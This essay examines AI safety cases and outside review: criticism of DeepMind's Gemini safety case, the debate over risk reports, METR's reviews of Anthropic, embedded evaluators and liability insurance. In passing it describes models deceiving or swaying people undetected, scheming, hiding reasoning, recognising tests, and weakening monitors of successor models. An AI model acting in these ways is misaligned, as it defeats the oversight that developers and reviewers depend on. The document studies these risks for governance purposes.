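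The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not say who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or what they could block. An AI also works faster than an employee, produces more than people can read, and may run as many copies that share the same flaw. In DeepMind's own tests, current models could sway people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. AI may also help write the software that monitors later models, so a misaligned model could weaken the checks on its successor.

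The third point is that testing a product is never enough without assurance about the organisation behind it. A developer needs to control changes between versions, protect the test software from tampering, and give someone the authority to stop a release. This is close to the York argument about decisions made throughout development. The reviewers were trying to prove only that DeepMind had not justified its claim that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm, not that Gemini would cause it.

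### How far the review's criticisms reach

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in any decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's published documentation cited it, but DeepMind's safety framework described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision. If DeepMind meant it only as research, it is much less surprising that it lacks a full hazard analysis, though the problem with the first premise remains.

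DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. A higher threshold would have weakened the CrowdStrike example. Some of their complaints concern the conventions of a particular notation, which matter less than the substance. Bloomfield co-wrote the review and co-created the method it applied.

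The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and said that its gaps reflected "the current state of the field". DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. It maintained that the case would still hold for the near future, but the reviewers found no estimate of the remaining risk and no explanation of why that risk was acceptable.

Time was a problem too. DeepMind limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months, and the review took three months. The review appeared in April 2026, long after the four-month period had ended. Meanwhile, AI companies were trying to improve planning and awareness of context, because these make a model more useful.

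### Safety cases or risk reports

Many AI safety researchers would accept much of this criticism, but some conclude that developers should publish something other than safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, proposes risk reports in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). A risk report would gather the evidence for and against catastrophic risk at a company, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and questions that nobody can yet answer, but it would not have to conclude that anything was safe.

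Greenblatt thinks writing a safety case has "bad epistemic effects" because it puts researchers in the position of arguing for safety. Leveson made the same complaint about confirmation bias, but Greenblatt adds a reason specific to AI companies. These companies would very probably go ahead even without a good safety case, so the people writing it would be under pressure to make the company look as good as possible.

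Greenblatt also describes a serious objection to risk reports. A company can hide damaging evidence or avoid looking for it. If the company has to prove safety, missing evidence counts against it, but in a risk report it can look as if there is no danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but expects a safety-case requirement to produce bad safety cases. He doubts that pointing out a bad one would lead to strong action, and thinks clear evidence of danger is more likely to.

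He also doubts that companies could prove their AI safe in time. For AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work, he suggests limiting the existential risk that a company creates over its whole lifetime to 0.25%. If such AI arrives within four years, he thinks there is a less than 20% chance that a company makes a safety case to roughly that standard. The company would have to protect the model from the most capable state hackers and rule out scheming. Even if the evidence on scheming were unusually reassuring, he might still put the probability of scheming at 3%, and other safeguards would have to reduce the risk about twelvefold. These figures are personal judgements, but someone more optimistic about scheming would still have to solve the security problem.

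Clymer, who helped introduce safety cases to AI, is more hopeful. He thinks a couple of years of careful research could justify more than 90% confidence that a superintelligent system was safe. That could still leave a risk forty times Greenblatt's limit. Clymer also prefers risk reports for the near term, because safety cases take more work and would restrict AI development more.

Clymer values safety cases mainly because they make researchers think more clearly, for example about failures too rare to appear in testing. If a model turns hostile in one conversation in a million, ten thousand test conversations would miss this 99% of the time, yet it would happen about 100 times in 100 million real ones. Clymer worries that one hostile copy might then persuade the others. Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes a similar benefit in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.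 His team had previously written safety cases for hypothetical models, and working on a real deployment changed the team's focus "quite dramatically".

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, doubts that there is enough political will for any burdensome form of assurance. He thinks AI safety researchers spend too much time on futures in which companies accept long delays. He attributes this to company staff not wanting to make their employers look reckless, and to outsiders fearing that discussing easier measures will lower expectations. He thinks about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would probably remove much of the danger from misaligned AI, but companies may lack the time or will to adopt them. On this view, work on elaborate safety cases could take effort away from precautions that companies might adopt.

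Feakins and colleagues at York reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case does what he wants, because its writers collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think he has described paper safety, which safety engineers have criticised for years. They are also wary of new names for safety cases, and point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected Haddon-Cave's term "Risk Cases".

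Their answer works well against the charge that safety cases leave out unwelcome evidence, because a hazard log begun before training is harder to slant than an argument written in the week of a release. Greenblatt suggests that a developer might also include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise.

York's answer does less to address his prediction that companies will go ahead without a good safety case. A British nuclear operator cannot load its fuel without an adequate safety case. Feakins and colleagues recognise that safety cases in other industries depend on this kind of governance, and they list governance for AI as a subject for future research.

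## Whether outside reviewers invited by developers are independent enough

AI developers choose their own outside reviewers. Most of the public record of these reviews concerns Anthropic and METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

The objection is that a company can influence a reviewer that it picks, pays and can silence, and can ignore one that has no power over it. Five questions show how far this applies to a given arrangement:

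- Who chooses the reviewer?
- Who pays?
- What may the reviewer see?
- What may the reviewer publish?
- Who can stop a release if the safety argument is inadequate?

The effect of fees and confidentiality on a reviewer's independence depends on the other terms of the review. ONR charges the companies it regulates, which does little harm because they can't choose another regulator. The FAA keeps manufacturers' trade secrets, but an FAA engineer who finds a fault in a confidential drawing can hold up the certificate without publishing the drawing. A reviewer who can't withhold approval has to rely on publicity, so limits on publication weaken that reviewer much more.

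### The case for inviting reviewers

Developers know their own systems best, and they can give reviewers access before any law requires it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine such material privately and publish their conclusions.

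Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician, reports having audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Any role without one goes unaudited, he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Few organisations outside the industry could assemble such a team.

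In an online discussion in 2024, an Anthropic employee called third-party audit "a fabricated option" because they knew of no outside organisation that could do it. Another commenter replied that METR had been keen to try but had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Someone at METR agreed that companies' reluctance to share information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. METR was also anxious to make clear that it did not officially oversee the AI companies.

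Both obstacles have since shrunk. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and about $71 million in funding commitments that METR raised in six months. Outside review is now possible, so the debate is now about its terms.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability.

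METR agreed that the risk was low, but it disputed part of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought training might have taught the model to pursue bad goals without writing about them, as a person acts out of habit. It also thought the model might recognise tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

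Anthropic changed a good deal in response to METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. In one case, Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing. METR had no power to compel an answer, but when it asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report.

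METR had to take much of what Anthropic told it on trust. It was able to interview only one employee to check the company's assurances, and it could not directly verify the company's estimates of the computing power used in training. METR said at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to manipulate the review.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The material included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR again found the risk low and again doubted whether the alignment tests would catch a model that recognised them or misbehaved unnoticed, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. METR judged that publishing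 the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. METR reviewed two versions of the report and published a separate assessment of each.

The third review, in May 2026, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, its questions were badly framed and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that a model could speed up AI research substantially without automating all of it.

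METR wrote that the report's evidence alone would probably have led it to reject the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them.

A nuclear licensee whose safety case had this weakness would have had to wait at a hold point, but Opus 4.6 was already in use when METR published its verdict. Using the model before then apparently caused no catastrophe, but the report gave readers little basis for predicting that.

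All three reviews criticised an argument Anthropic had written. METR distinguishes such reviews from a full independent assessment, in which the outsider builds its own case for or against safety. A critic can spot a bad survey but may miss a danger the developer never raised. The assurance engineers who reviewed DeepMind's safety case went further by writing counter-cases, but they had little contact with the company.

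### The terms agreed in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. To let outsiders verify a slowdown, he proposed that each company embed evaluators with employee-like access, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

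Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that the two companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The parties also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would protect secrets, but because there are few reviewers, it would also leave fewer available to each company.

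Two days later Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only within categories fixed in advance, but it decides which passages fall into them.

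The loss of Anthropic's veto matters because a reviewer who knows that a veto exists may soften a criticism in advance, even if the developer doesn't use it. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could block a whole review or redact any part of it under the earlier terms, though it redacted nothing in that review.

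Payment is a bigger problem with Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has a reason to avoid findings that would keep a new version of Claude off the market.

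Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source existed yet. It has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators. It has also proposed a law that would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, an assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers pick the most lenient reviewer. In making these proposals, Anthropic concedes much of the objection about who chooses and pays the reviewers.

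### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came closer to building an independent case. METR set out to make its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, rather than only review the company's. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers, between August and late October. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

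Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it, according to Brinsa.

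Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a legitimate reason for withholding them if the danger comes partly from companies racing each other. Withholding them also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell from the published text how much each reason mattered.

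The assessment did show that private access is useful. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, Brinsa writes. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Without METR's review, the public would have had only the more reassuring wording.

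On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was free to publish that disagreement, nearly four months after 15 July, but Anthropic still decides what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

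### Reviewers who work inside the company

Chiodo thinks auditors need to talk to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Embedded evaluators can do that, but Chiodo told Krywko that they get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Boeing's authorised representatives had a stronger conflict of this kind, since Boeing employed them while they did the FAA's work.

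SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

METR's record so far is better than this suggests. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and questioned the company's reading of its own threshold in November. But both times, as in the pilot and the Opus 4.6 review, METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. It has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a valuable model was too dangerous to release, which is when friendship and access would matter most.

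Working inside a company may also affect evaluators' test results. In August the non-profit Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and were more cautious with employees of AI companies. Krywko notes that the effect was small on average. Still, a model may treat an evaluator using a company laptop as an employee, so embedded teams should also test models the way an ordinary customer would use them.

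Chiodo told Krywko that a company whose first proposal includes a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because aviation regulators keep secrets too. Edwards is more careful, saying that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei has said Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Anthropic would apply that rule itself. Having a neutral arbiter decide disputed redactions would meet Edwards's concern without exposing trade secrets.

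Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The two have similar access, but a bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. SE Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The US government has extended outside review to more companies, though not by law. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027.

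The companies will write the audit standards themselves, and the auditors will start before those standards are final. The pledges are voluntary, and the audits have no deadline. Companies that have had little outside scrutiny may still learn something from an audit, as Anthropic did in METR's pilot.

| Reviewer | Who chooses | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish | Who can stop a release or project |
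|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONR | Parliament | Licensees, through compulsory charges | What it needs to judge the case | Its decisions, within security limits | ONR |
| FAA | Congress | Public funds | Design data and test results | Its decisions, but not trade secrets | FAA |
| METR, earlier reviews | Anthropic | METR's donors | Unredacted reports and answers to questions | Whatever Anthropic did not veto or redact | Anthropic |
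| METR, embedded staff | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies desks and equipment | Much of what Anthropic's risk teams see | Findings, less Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | No common standard | No common standard | Anthropic |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Each company | Not specified | Not specified | Each company |

Access and publication have improved since 2025, at least for METR. The last column has not changed.

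### Compulsory insurance instead of chosen auditors

Under several American bills, the state would license private auditors, called "independent verification organisations", which would compete to certify that developers meet safety outcomes set by the state. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically still choose and pay their certifiers, which means a strict certifier could lose customers to a lenient one.

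AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money on claims, so it would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more for weak ones. If the law barred developers from operating without cover, insurers could also stop a release by refusing cover, which no reviewer at Anthropic can do.

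The incentive is weakest for the worst accidents. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year, so the premium only has to reflect a hundredth of the expected damage. Nuclear power had the same problem. Private insurers would not cover the largest possible accidents, and in 1957 the US Congress capped operators' liability and promised public money above the insured amount.

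Insurers also normally set premiums from past claims, and there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened. They would pay only for harm that a court could trace to the developer, and tracing it may be difficult when a criminal has misused a model. And they would need to hire from the same small pool of experts as METR and the accord's auditors. Insurance looks more promising for accidents on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, which happen often enough for insurers to learn from them and are small enough for insurers to cover.
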